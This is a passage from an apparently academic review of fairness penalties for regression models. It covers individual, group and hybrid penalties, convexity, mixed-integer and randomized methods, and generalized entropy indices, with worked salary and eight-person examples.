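| Two ranges (below 4, above 4) | 1 | 0 |
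| Four ranges with one cross pair each | 2 | 1 |

With a single range, the hybrid equals f2 with equal weights. With one cross pair per range, nothing can cancel, so the hybrid works like f1 on those pairs. Someone who chooses the ranges after seeing the predictions could make model Q look either perfectly fair or less than perfectly fair.

Another drawback of wide ranges is that they mix people whose outcomes differ. Suppose a range covers sentences from 24 to 60 months, and within it one group averages 35 months and the other 45. A perfect model would reproduce this 10-month gap and be penalized for it. Narrow ranges reduce this problem but contain fewer people, so chance affects each average more. With fixed ranges of any width, sentences of 59 and 61 months could also fall on different sides of an edge and never be compared, a problem the smooth outcome weight avoids.

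Do and colleagues use ranges in their penalty. Within each range, they square the gaps before averaging, as in f1, but divide by the number of cross pairs in that range, as in f3. For yes/no outcomes, this matches the row of the common-scale table in which no gaps cancel. With more than two groups, they do the same for every pair of groups.

Each range must contain at least one person from every group, or some of the averages would not exist. Do and colleagues therefore start with up to 100 ranges and reduce the number until every range meets this condition. When each range held the same number of people, this left an average of 25 ranges for data on patients with Parkinson's disease, 8 for students' grades, and 2.75 for crime in American communities, which had three racial groups. In the crime data, each range covered more than a third of the communities on average, so people in very different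 circumstances counted as having the same outcome. With ranges of equal length, the corresponding numbers were 7, 5 and 4.2. Changing the number of ranges somewhat altered the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but more ranges did not consistently improve the results.

Ranges can also differ in importance, like the two labels in f3. Germino and colleagues describe a financial firm where rating a high-risk client as low-risk is more costly than the reverse. In their example, two groups have the same average error overall, but one group has larger errors among high-risk clients. A hybrid with extra weight on the high-risk range could detect a difference there, provided the errors mostly go in one direction. If half the clients in that range were rated far too high and half far too low, the average gap could still be 0.

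### A weighted sum of two penalties

The more common kind of hybrid keeps two separate penalties and adds them:

total loss = prediction error + λ_G × group unfairness + λ_I × individual unfairness

Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that adding penalties to the loss was the most common way to combine both kinds of fairness, used in nine of the 16 papers they selected. The individual and group terms can use different definitions, so a modeller could, for example, combine the mean gap with a penalty based on distance between features. This flexibility is the main advantage over f3, which uses only outcomes.

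If the two terms are f2 and f1 with equal weights on all pairs, the earlier formulas give

λ_G × f2 + λ_I × f1 = (λ_G + λ_I) × (m₁ − m₂)² + λ_I × (v₁ + v₂)

Because f1 already includes the mean gap, adding f2 only gives that gap more weight relative to spread. This can be useful when the modeller mainly wants to close the gap, since f1 alone may reduce spread instead.

A weighted sum of f1 and f2 cannot replace f3. Models P and R have the same f1 and the same f2, so every weighted sum gives them the same value, even though P favours group B at low outcomes and group A at high ones, while R favours neither group. The sum also penalises model Q whenever λ_I is above 0, but f3 does not.

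The two weights are hard to choose because the penalties can be on different scales. If one penalty typically runs to 50 and the other to 0.5, setting λ_G equal to λ_I doesn't make the two kinds of fairness equally important. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on the choice. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) proposes dividing an individual penalty by its value in the model trained without any fairness limit. The result runs from 0 to 1, so it can be combined in a weighted average with group measures on the same scale. This method wouldn't work for f2 if the unrestricted model were P, because P's f2 is 0 and the method would divide by it.

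The software package described in *fairml* (Scutari, 2023) offers this kind of weighted average and attributes the idea to Berk and colleagues, but f3 is not a weighted average of f1 and f2. The package's individual measure also differs from f1 in two ways that are easy to miss.

One difference is the weight, which is the absolute difference between the two outcomes, so it grows as outcomes move apart, whereas the weight in f1 shrinks. Two people with the same outcome get a weight of 0, although such pairs get the largest weight in f1.

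The measure also differs in comparing only the part of each prediction that comes directly from the sensitive attributes. With a single yes/no attribute, that part differs by the attribute's coefficient α in every cross pair and by 0 within each group, so the measure equals α² times the sum of the weights. Dividing by its value in the unrestricted model, where the coefficient is α₀, removes the weights and leaves (α/α₀)². Halving the coefficient gives 0.25 regardless of anyone's outcome. In this case, the "individual" measure contains no information about individuals, and combining it with a group measure adds little. With several attributes, the outcomes affect the result, so the direction of the weight matters.

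### Whether the penalties are accuracy in disguise

A perfect model scores 0 on all three penalties in the eight-person example. Berk and colleagues raise the objection that, if accurate predictions automatically give low penalties, the penalties might only be an unusual measure of accuracy. They reply that perfect models almost never exist in practice, and that between two models of similar accuracy, the penalties are lower for the one that treats people with similar outcomes from different groups more alike.

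Models P and R illustrate the reply. Both are off by 1 for all eight people, so they have the same mean squared error, which does not depend on the direction of an error or the group of the person affected. But f3 is 2 for model P and 0 for model R, because P's errors systematically favour one group at each outcome.

More generally, a model can have low penalties without being accurate, although accuracy does limit unfairness as these penalties measure it. When two people have the same outcome, the gap between their predictions equals the difference between their errors. If every error is small, every such gap must be small, but large errors also give small gaps if they are all alike. For example, a model that adds 10 months to everyone's correct sentence has a mean squared error of 100 and the same penalties as a perfect model.

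With the smooth weight for numerical outcomes, the penalties can work against accuracy. Berk and colleagues say only that their penalties are "small" for a perfect model, because people with slightly different outcomes still have a substantial weight and should get different predictions. If outcomes follow the same bell curve in both groups, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, f1 is about 0.18 for a perfect model. Multiplying its predictions by c changes f1 to 0.18 × c² and the mean squared error to (1 − c)². At λ = 1, the total is smallest when c is about 0.85. Training would therefore pull every prediction about 15% of the way towards the average, even though a perfect model was available and the groups did not differ.

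### Whether the penalties reward constant predictions

A constant prediction always passes the individual fairness conditions, and the same objection applies to these penalties because a constant leaves no gaps, which makes f1, f2 and f3 all 0. Berk and colleagues accept this, and on all six of their datasets training approached a constant model as λ grew. Do and colleagues use the same trivial solution, in which all weights are 0, to prove that a model can always meet their criterion.

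The objection is much stronger for f1 than for f2. Since f1 includes the spread of predictions among people with similar outcomes, a linear model can usually bring it to 0 only by setting all its weights to 0. f2 is 0 when the positive and negative gaps balance, which can happen even if predictions vary widely. Suppose group 1 averages two more years of schooling than group 2 but four fewer years of experience. A salary model that adds $2,000 per year of schooling and $1,000 per year of experience has no mean gap between the groups, because the $4,000 differences cancel. With equal weights on all pairs, f2 is then 0, although predicted salaries still depend on both features.

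Therefore, f2 alone does not push a linear model with several features towards being constant, however large λ becomes. The constant models in the experiments may instead result from the penalty on large weights that Berk and colleagues added to limit overfitting. They chose its strength separately for each λ and observed that it increased with λ, which would make the predictions closer to constant whichever fairness penalty they used.

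## What convex formulations make possible, and where they stop

Berk and colleagues designed their individual, group and hybrid penalties (f1, f2 and f3) to be convex, so training can find the globally best linear or logistic model for any penalty weight λ. Many other fairness measures are not convex, and researchers have found several ways to work with them.

### Why the penalties are convex

A function of the weights is convex if it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. In particular, its value for a model halfway between two others can't exceed the average of its values for those two. The proof for the three penalties takes four steps:

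1. The gap in a cross pair is w · (xᵢ − xⱼ), which is linear in the weights w because the constant b cancels.
2. The square of a linear function is convex. If two models have gaps of g and h for the same pair, the halfway model has a gap of (g + h)/2. Its square is below the average of g² and h² by (g − h)²/4.
3. f1 multiplies these squares by outcome weights, which are never negative, and adds them up. A sum of this kind is also convex.
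4. f2 adds up the gaps first, which gives another linear function, and then squares the total. f3 does this for each label and adds the two squares.

The same proof works with a separate model for each group if w contains the weights of both models, because each gap is still linear in w.

The training loss is convex too. Squared error is convex because it is the square of y − ŷ, which is linear in the weights. For a positive outcome, the log loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the weighted sum, and it is convex because its slope never falls as s grows. Adding λ times a convex penalty keeps the whole problem convex.

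Convexity also explains why the penalties in logistic regression compare weighted sums, although gaps between probabilities would be easier to interpret. If two people have different positive values of a single feature, their probabilities are equal when its weight is 0. As the weight rises, the gap between them grows and then shrinks as both probabilities approach 1, so it is not a convex function of the weight.

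### Matrix forms and the closed-form solution

Both f1 and f2 can be written so that the data appear only in a matrix M or a vector v:

f1 = wᵀMw, where M = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

f2 = (wᵀv)², where v = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

M has one row and one column per feature. With equal weights on all pairs, v contains the differences between the groups' average features.

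For linear regression, subtract the average from every feature and from the outcome, so that the constant b drops out. With f1 and a squared weight penalty, training minimises

(1/n) × ‖y − Xw‖² + λ × wᵀMw + γ × ‖w‖²

where X has one row per person. At the minimum the gradient is 0:

−(2/n) × Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λMw + 2γw = 0

Writing H for XᵀX/n and c for Xᵀy/n, the solution is

w = (H + λM + γI)⁻¹c

For f2, vvᵀ replaces M. Any γ > 0 guarantees that the inverse exists and the solution is unique. Berk and colleagues print the objective with γ‖w‖ instead of γ‖w‖². That version is also convex, but it doesn't have this closed-form solution.

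As an example, a salary model uses two features, schooling and experience. Both are measured in standard deviations and are uncorrelated across the whole workforce, so H is the identity matrix. The two groups are equal in size, and group 1 averages one unit more schooling and one unit less experience than group 2. Without a fairness penalty, the best weights are 3 for schooling and 1 for experience, in thousands of dollars, so c = (3, 1).

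With equal weights on all pairs, v = (1, −1). M is the sum of vvᵀ and the two groups' covariance matrices, which here gives 2.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. For f2 with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0, the equations are

1.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 3 and −0.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1

and the solution is w = (2.5, 1.5). The mean gap between the groups falls from $2,000 to $1,000. The table gives the results for other values of λ, with the mean gap in thousands of dollars and the increase in mean squared error over the unrestricted model.

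| λ | Weights with f1 | Mean gap | Added error | Weights with f2 | Mean gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4, 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.72 | 2.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.29 | 6.59 | 2.2, 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| Very large | 0, 0 | 0 | 10 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

The individual penalty shrinks both weights until everyone gets the same prediction. The group penalty lowers the weight on schooling, where group 1 is ahead, and raises the weight on experience, where group 2 is ahead. By the end, the weight on experience is twice what it is in the most accurate model.

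### Fairness limits and whole frontiers

Because the problem is convex, two teams with the same data, penalty and λ should get the same predictions, whatever software they use. If their results differ, the cause can't be that one solver got trapped in a suboptimal local minimum.

Each λ also corresponds to a fairness limit, even in a problem that isn't convex. For example, at λ = 0.5, the f2 solution has a mean gap of 1 and is the most accurate linear model with a gap of at most 1. If the problem is convex, the reverse is also true, so for any limit above 0, some λ gives the most accurate model within it. A regulator could therefore set a limit in dollars, and the modeller could search for the λ that meets it.

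By varying λ, a modeller can trace the entire Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither error nor unfairness can improve without the other getting worse. This could fail without convexity. Suppose only three models exist, with errors of 0, 6 and 10 and unfairness of 10, 6 and 0. The middle model is on the frontier because neither of the others beats it on both measures. But no λ selects it, because its error plus λ times its unfairness, 6 + 6λ, is below the first model's 10λ only if λ is above 1.5, and below the third model's 10 only if λ is below 0.67.

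*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that in linear regression with at least two features, the achievable pairs of errors for two groups form a convex set. Under a balance condition, varying the weight on the two groups' errors then produces the whole frontier.

A convex frontier also means that each further reduction in unfairness increases error by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. In the salary example, using f2 to cut the mean gap from $2,000 to $1,800 adds 0.02 to the mean squared error, while cutting the gap from $200 to zero adds 0.38.

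Several fairness terms can be combined in one problem without extra difficulty. With weights λ₁ on f1 and λ₂ on f2, the matrix to invert is H + λ₁M + λ₂vvᵀ + γI. The problem would also stay convex if a modeller penalised f1 while keeping f2 below a fixed limit.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of cross pairs is n₁ × n₂. In the version of the Adult dataset of American census records that Berk and colleagues used, the smaller gender group has 10,771 people and the larger has 21,790, which gives about 235 million pairs. But the outcome weights don't depend on w, so a program can go through the pairs once, store M, which has only 196 entries for 14 features, and reuse it for every λ.

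For yes/no outcomes, the program can skip the pairs and compute M from each group's average features and covariance matrix within each label. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but each step of its training can use the stored M.

Berk and colleagues used samples of about 450 to 24,000 pairs, depending on the dataset, partly because larger samples could make their solver unstable. Giving the solver M instead of a separate term for every pair might have avoided this.

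### Why the group penalty ended in constant models

The group penalty alone doesn't force a constant model, because f2 is 0 for every w perpendicular to v. With the 128 features in the crime data, w can still vary in 127 dimensions. In the salary example, increasing λ moves both weights close to 2 as long as γ stays small.

Berk and colleagues' models nevertheless became constant, probably because γ rose along with λ. For each λ, they used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the γ that gave the lowest total of error plus λ times unfairness across the held-out folds.

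This procedure can favour a constant model even when the group penalty does not. The groups' average features differ slightly from sample to sample, so a model with no gap in the training data will usually have a small one in the held-out data. Suppose v is (1, −1) in training but (1.1, −0.9) in the held-out data. The weights 2 and 2 then give a gap of 0.4 and an f2 of 0.16. At λ = 1,000, this adds 160 to the total, whereas a constant model adds only 10, all from error. Cross-validation would therefore choose a γ large enough to flatten the predictions. Using only a sample of the pairs makes v noisier and the problem worse.

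The unsquared weight penalty may also have contributed. Moving the weights a small distance t away from 0 reduces the squared error by at most about 2‖c‖ × t and adds γ × t to the weight penalty. The fairness penalties change only in proportion to t², so they are negligible when t is small. Once γ reaches 2‖c‖, which is about 6.3 in the salary example, the best weights are exactly 0 for every λ, whereas a squared penalty would only bring them close to 0.

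Berk and colleagues note that the group penalty is more prone to overfitting than the individual one and tends to get a larger γ. They add that this sometimes made group fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than individual fairness. The far end of their group frontiers is therefore a poor guide to how much requiring equal averages reduces accuracy.

### Measures that are not convex

Statistical parity compares whole distributions, and distances between distributions are generally not convex in the weights. To see why, suppose groups C and D have two people each, and each person has two features. One model uses only the first feature, another uses only the second, and the model halfway between them gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

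| Person | Features | First feature only | Second feature only | Halfway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under each of the first two models, both groups have one prediction of 0 and one of 1, so their distributions match exactly. Under the halfway model, group C still has 0 and 1, but both members of group D have 0.5. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances both rise from 0 to 0.5, so neither is convex. The group averages are equal under all three models, so f2 with equal weights stays at 0 even though the distributions differ under the halfway model.

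Parity at a single cutoff isn't convex either, because the number of people above the cutoff jumps as the weights change. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) show in *Fair and Accurate Regression* that training a linear model with such a measure is NP-hard, even with one cutoff and no loss term, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, even with f1 and squared error, because their predictions are not linear in the weights. The simplest two-layer network predicts w₁ × w₂ × x. When the weights are (2, 0) or (0, 2), its predictions are constant and f1 is 0. At the midpoint, (1, 1), the prediction is x and f1 is usually above 0, which makes f1 nonconvex in the weights. The penalties can still be added to the training loss, but training may stop at a local minimum, and a frontier traced by varying λ may then have gaps or include poor models.

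### Mixed-integer models and their relaxations

Deza and colleagues represent each jump directly. For each person and each of 41 thresholds, a variable z is 1 if the prediction exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Averaging z over a group gives the share of its predictions above that threshold. A solver can find the best model by branch and bound, which repeatedly fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and discards branches that cannot contain the optimum.

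The solver decides which branches to discard by solving a relaxed problem in which z can take fractional values. The obvious formulation links z to the prediction only through a very large constant, so the solver can set every z to 0.5. Both groups then appear to have half their members above every threshold. This solution looks perfectly fair and has the same error as ordinary regression, so the relaxation gives no useful information about fairness.

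The formulation of Deza and colleagues penalizes fractional values of z. When z is 0.5, the prediction is an equal mixture of one value below the threshold and one above it, and the loss is the average of their two losses. For a person with an outcome of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the lower value can be 0.3, with no loss, but the upper value must be at least 0.5, with a squared error of at least 0.04. The loss at z = 0.5 is therefore at least 0.02.

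In tests on artificial data with 15 to 100 people, the obvious relaxation gave a value that was on average 76.9% below that of the best known solution, and the stronger one gave a value 16.9% below. When the solver stopped, after at most an hour, the average remaining gap was 36.6% with the obvious relaxation and 4.9% with the stronger one. Even so, Deza and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical for more than about 100 people.

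For larger datasets they solve only the relaxation and use its weights as the model. This took about 5 seconds on the crime data and 56 seconds on records of 20,649 law students, compared with 191 and 1,417 seconds for the method of Agarwal and colleagues. Across the linear regression tests, the relaxation was about 33 times faster on average, with similar or better accuracy at the same level of fairness. But getting the distance from parity below 0.07 was difficult on the artificial data, because allowing fractions let the solver underestimate the true distance.

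A second method starts from the relaxed solution and improves one weight at a time. As that weight changes, measured unfairness stays constant until someone's prediction crosses a threshold, so the method only has to check these crossing points and the value with the lowest loss. It produced fairer models but took 628 seconds on average on the full law school data.

The exact optimum is not always best on new data. When Deza and colleagues trained for parity at one cutoff, many predictions ended up very close to it, so small changes in the features could move people across it. Adding artificial thresholds on both sides of the cutoff reduced this problem. On new data, the relaxation with several thresholds slightly outperformed the exact solution with one.

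More recently, Charpentier and colleagues adjust an existing model's predictions to achieve parity at chosen thresholds, without searching over weights. They allow only predictions on a fixed grid. The best adjustment then has a closed form, and the loss from using a grid vanishes as the grid becomes finer. They need outcomes only for the original model, because they calibrate the adjustment on data without outcomes.

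### Choosing among models at random

Agarwal and colleagues make statistical parity convex by allowing the predictor to choose among several models at random. The expected loss and the expected share of each group above a cutoff are then averages over the models, weighted by the probability of choosing each one, so both are linear in those probabilities. In the example with groups C and D, averaging the weights of the two fair models produced an unfair one, but choosing between the models by coin toss keeps the groups' distributions equal.

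The algorithm finds the probabilities in repeated rounds:

1. It divides the range of predictions into a grid, with 40 cutoffs in the experiments, and gives each fairness limit a price.
2. It trains a model whose loss includes these prices, so that a prediction above a cutoff costs more or less depending on the person's group.
3. It raises the prices of limits that the model exceeds and lowers the others. It then trains again, until the average of all models so far is close to optimal.

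The final predictor picks one of the trained models at random. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its loss and its violations of the limits approach their targets as the data grow. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the best model each time, which may be hard. In practice, they used approximations. One turns step 2 into weighted classification with a row for every combination of person and cutoff, which they ran only on datasets of about 2,000 records. A faster one replaces each person's outcome with an adjusted target and runs ordinary least squares.

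In their tests the method greatly reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, except on the crime data. But Deza and colleagues found that the resulting predictors assigned high probabilities to accurate, less fair models and low probabilities to fair, inaccurate ones. If an organisation drew one model and used it for everyone, it would probably get one of the less fair ones. Drawing a new model for each person would avoid this, but two identical applicants could then get different predictions.

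### Limiting the variance due to sensitive attributes

*Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama et al., 2018) solves a nonconvex problem exactly. As *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* explains, the method first removes from each ordinary feature the part that the sensitive attributes can predict linearly. It then fits a linear model on the sensitive attributes, with weights α, and what remains of the features, with weights β. The fairness limit r is the largest share of the variance in predictions that may come from the sensitive attributes. The method handles several sensitive attributes at once, including numerical ones such as age.

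The limit is not convex, because it restricts a ratio. With one attribute and one remaining feature, both with a variance of 1 and with coefficients α and β, the attribute's share of the variance in predictions is α²/(α² + β²). When α = 0.5, the share is 20% if β is 1 or −1, but 100% at the midpoint, where β is 0. Komiyama and colleagues used results from global optimisation to convert the problem into a convex one with the same solution.

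The attributes' share of the variance can also fall because the ordinary features contribute more. In a simulated example, tightening the limit on this share at first pushed the ordinary features' weights, β, above their least-squares values. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* prevents this by keeping β at its least-squares values and applying a ridge penalty only to the attributes' weights, α. A larger penalty always reduces the attributes' share, so a one-dimensional search finds the penalty that matches any limit. If the ordinary features contribute a variance of 4 and a single attribute with α = 1 contributes 1, the attribute's share is 20%. A limit of 5% requires α² = 4 × 0.05/0.95, so α falls to 0.46.

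In tests on five datasets, the ridge method generally predicted new data more accurately than the method of Komiyama and colleagues at the same limit, though the difference was negligible on two. On several datasets it also had a lower error on the training data, which should be impossible if the Komiyama method finds the exact optimum. The paper's explanation is that the proof of exactness relies on conditions that these datasets violate or nearly violate, such as the absence of near-duplicate sensitive attributes.

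Both methods control only linear relationships. For instance, with r = 0, predictions have no correlation with age, but the youngest and oldest people could still get higher predictions than everyone else.

### Kernels and continuous sensitive attributes

Convexity requires predictions to be linear in the weights, but they can be nonlinear in the original features. Kernel methods replace those features with a large, possibly infinite, set of transformed features and fit a linear model to them. This allows complicated nonlinear predictions while keeping squared error and average gaps convex.

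Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, apply a kernel method to sensitive attributes such as age or financial status. They divide both the outcome and the attribute into ranges. Within each range of outcomes, their original condition compares how often predictions fall in the correct range for people in different ranges of the attribute. This involves counting, so it isn't convex. They replace the counts with average signed errors, and the condition becomes

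Σ |w · (u_kp − u_kq)| ≤ ε, summed over outcome ranges k and pairs of attribute ranges p and q

where u_kp is the average of the transformed features for people in outcome range k and attribute range p. The condition closely resembles f3 with ranges in place of labels, except that it uses absolute values instead of squares.

Because the replacement compares averages, it can hide differences in spread. Oneto and colleagues prove that the convex condition approximates the original well if the two measures are close on the data, which an analyst can check and would have to check for each new dataset. They report that the measures were close in their experiments on the crime data and on data from about 5,000 students at the University of Genoa.

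### Convexity and the choice of measure

A measure can be convex without capturing fairness well. f1 is convex for any fixed, nonnegative outcome weights. The measure in the *fairml* package is convex even though its weights grow as two people's outcomes move apart, the opposite of what Berk and colleagues intended. A penalty on the gap in predictions between people with odd and even birth dates would also be convex, although that gap is irrelevant to fairness.

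*Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) compared f1 and f2 with penalties designed to approximate statistical parity or outcome-conditional parity. On the crime data, f2 was about as efficient as the best of these penalties at some settings, but it did not satisfy either condition perfectly at any setting. f1 didn't satisfy them either, and seemed to reflect a quite different idea of fairness. A better solver would not change this, because requiring equal averages, or small gaps between people with similar outcomes, is different from requiring equal distributions.

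## Inequality indices that split unfairness within and between groups

Economists use inequality indices to measure in one number how unequally a country's income is distributed. Some of these indices split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) applies such indices to predictions. It treats the whole index as individual unfairness and the between-group part as group unfairness, so both are on the same scale.

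### Benefits and the index

The calculation starts by giving each person a benefit, which is the prediction minus the true outcome plus a constant c:

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + c

This assumes that people prefer higher predictions, as they would for salaries. Someone with a correct prediction has a benefit of c, and an underestimate lowers it. Speicher and colleagues work mainly with yes/no decisions and set c to 1. An applicant wrongly denied a loan then has a benefit of 0, one who gets a correct decision has 1, and one who gets an undeserved loan has 2. They say the approach extends to regression but don't test it there.

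The generalized entropy index measures how unequal the benefits are:

GE = 1 / (n × α × (α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

Here μ is the average benefit and α is an exponent that the analyst chooses. Larger exponents make the index more sensitive to differences among people with high benefits. Exponents of 0 and 1 need separate formulas. The version for 1 is the Theil index, which *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses as its measure of individual fairness. With an exponent of 2, the formula simplifies to

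GE = (variance of the benefits) / (2μ²)

Speicher and colleagues chose this family because it has properties that they want in any measure of unfairness:

- Only the benefits count, not who receives them.
- Duplicating the whole population leaves the index unchanged, and so does multiplying every benefit by the same number.
- Moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, as long as the two don't swap places.
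- The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit.
- The index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part.

The Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, lacks the last property.

### The exact split

The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the indices inside each group. For groups g with n_g members and average benefit μ_g,

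GE = Σ (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)^α × GE_g + 1/(α(α − 1)) × Σ (n_g/n) × [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. When the exponent is 2, this is the standard rule that the total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages, with each term divided by 2μ².

Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with ten people in groups of two, four and four. One classifier gives the groups average benefits of 1, 1.25 and 0.75. The index is 0.2, of which 0.025, or one eighth, comes from differences between the groups.

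In regression, a group's average benefit is c plus its average error (prediction minus true value). The between-group part is therefore 0 when all groups have the same average error. A perfect model always meets this condition, though it can fail mean parity.

The between-group part also depends on the average benefit across all people. In another example from Speicher and colleagues, group A makes up 70% of the people who should get a negative prediction and group B makes up 30%. The benefit is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a false positive. If the false positive rates are 80% in A and 60% in B, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04, although the difference between the groups is the same size. The variance of the group averages is equal in both cases, but the overall average benefit is lower in the first, and the index divides the variance by the square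 of that average.

### How this differs from similarity-based fairness

The Lipschitz and (ε, δ) conditions limit the gap between predictions for similar people. The index compares the errors of all people, similar or not, so it needs no similarity metric. Speicher and colleagues see this as an advantage because a model that predicts the same value for everyone, or ranks everyone in reverse order, can satisfy a similarity condition. Predicting 4 for all eight people in the running example gives an index of 0.5 with c = 1, while a perfect model gets 0.

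However, the index ignores errors that everyone shares. A model that adds $5,000 to every correct salary has an index of 0.

The two approaches can also conflict. In the earlier example of two equally careful drivers with very different claims, individual fairness based on careful driving requires the same prediction for both. Because their claims differ, the same prediction gives them different benefits, which raises the index. Whenever outcomes depend partly on luck, only a model that also predicted the luck could have an index of 0 without making the same error for everyone.

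Speicher and colleagues assume that the recorded outcome is what each person deserves, so the objection about biased records applies here too. An underpaid woman has the same benefit as a fairly paid man if the model predicts both their salaries exactly.

### Eight people and the choice of constant

With c = 1, the benefits under model P are 0, 2, 2 and 2 in group A and 2, 2, 0 and 2 in group B. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so the index with an exponent of 2 is 0.75/4.5, or 0.167. The benefits under model Q are 0, 2, 0 and 2 in group A and 1 for everyone in group B. The average is 1, the variance is 0.5 and the index is 0.25. The two groups have the same average benefit under each model, so all of the inequality lies within groups.

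Model Q therefore looks less fair, although f1 ranks P as the less fair one. Q's benefits vary less, but P overestimates six of the eight people, and its higher average benefit makes the variation look smaller. This advantage shrinks as the constant grows:

| Constant c | Model P | Model Q | Lower index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.250 | P |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.0625 | P |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.028 | Q |

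The ranking reverses at a constant of about 2.2, although no prediction has changed. To see why, let m be the average error. Then

GE = (MSE − m²) / (2 × (c + m)²)

When the constant is large, m hardly affects the denominator, so the index ranks models by the variance of their errors. When the constant is small, a model can improve its index a lot by overestimating people's outcomes.

The formula also shows that the index can reduce to a measure of accuracy. Ordinary linear regression with a constant term has an average error of exactly 0 on its training data, so the index is MSE/(2c²), and among such models the one with the lowest index is the most accurate. The split can still be informative, because it separates the part of the squared error that comes from differences between the groups' average errors.

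For yes/no decisions, 1 is a natural constant because the benefits must not be negative and no error is below −1. Errors in regression have no such limit. If the worst underestimate in a salary dataset is $40,000, the constant must be at least $40,000. If next year's data contain an underestimate of $60,000, the analyst has to raise the constant and recalculate the earlier results to keep them comparable. One unusual person can therefore change the index for everyone and perhaps reverse the ranking of two models. When some benefits are negative, the formula produces a number with an exponent of 2 but fails with an exponent of 0.5, because negative numbers have no real square root.

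Even for yes/no decisions, researchers can choose the constant. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, require it to be above 1, which excludes the value that Speicher and colleagues use. They prove a limit on how far the index in a sample can be from its value in the population. With an exponent of 2, raising the constant from 1.6 to 2 lowers this limit by more than two thirds. But they warn that a very large constant makes the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to detect.

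The index also depends on whether people benefit from higher or lower predictions. If the eight predictions were prison terms, people would prefer low ones, so the benefit would be the outcome minus the prediction, plus c. With c = 1, model Q's index would stay at 0.25, but model P's would rise from 0.167 to 1.5.

### Reducing only the between-group part

Most methods for group fairness target differences between groups. Speicher and colleagues argue that this can increase unfairness overall. Their argument has three premises:

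1. The index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part.
2. Two modellers choose from the same set of models, under the same limit on prediction error. One minimises the whole index and the other minimises only the between-group part.
3. The model with the lowest total does not also have the lowest possible between-group part.

The modeller who considers only the between-group part therefore ends up with a higher total. If the total were no higher, the other modeller would have preferred the same model, since ties go to the model with the smaller between-group part. Because the first modeller's model has a higher total despite a lower between-group part, its within-group part must be higher by more than its between-group part is lower.

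Suppose only two models meet the error limit, the groups are equal in size and c is 3. The first model overestimates everyone in one group by 1 and is correct for the other group. Its index is 0.01, all of it between groups. The second overestimates half of each group by 2 and underestimates the other half by 2. Its index is 0.22, all of it within groups. A modeller who looked only at the between-group part would choose the second model.

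The proof is valid, but it compares the chosen model with the best possible one, not with a model trained without any fairness requirement, so it doesn't establish that group fairness methods usually make things worse than ordinary training. The argument also matters only to someone who considers a unit of inequality equally bad within and between groups. Speicher and colleagues accept that legal reasons, or the need to redress particular social prejudices, may justify concentrating on the between-group part.

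### Finer groups

The size of the between-group part depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. Speicher and colleagues prove that subdividing groups never lowers it, because any difference between the new subgroups' averages moves from the within-group part to the between-group part. If every person is a separate group, there is no within-group inequality, so the between-group part equals the whole index.

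In the eight-person example with c = 1, the between-group shares are:

| Groups | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0% | 0% |
| A and B, each divided by profile | 33% | 0% |
| Eight individuals | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the groups by profile shows that model P has opposite biases at low and high profiles. It shows no difference in average benefit under model Q, where the average is 1 in all four subgroups.

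The between-group part thus links group fairness to individual fairness, and the number of groups determines where a measure falls between the two. But a larger between-group share doesn't always mean that errors differ systematically between groups, because the averages of small groups also differ by chance. If errors fell at random on 5,000 people divided into 500 groups, about 10% of the inequality would be between groups on average.

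### Results for classifiers

In 2018, Speicher and colleagues tested the index only on yes/no predictions. They predicted whether 44,434 people earned more than $50,000 using the Adult data, and whether 5,786 defendants would avoid reoffending for two years using the COMPAS data. They used a constant of 1 and an exponent of 2, and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data.

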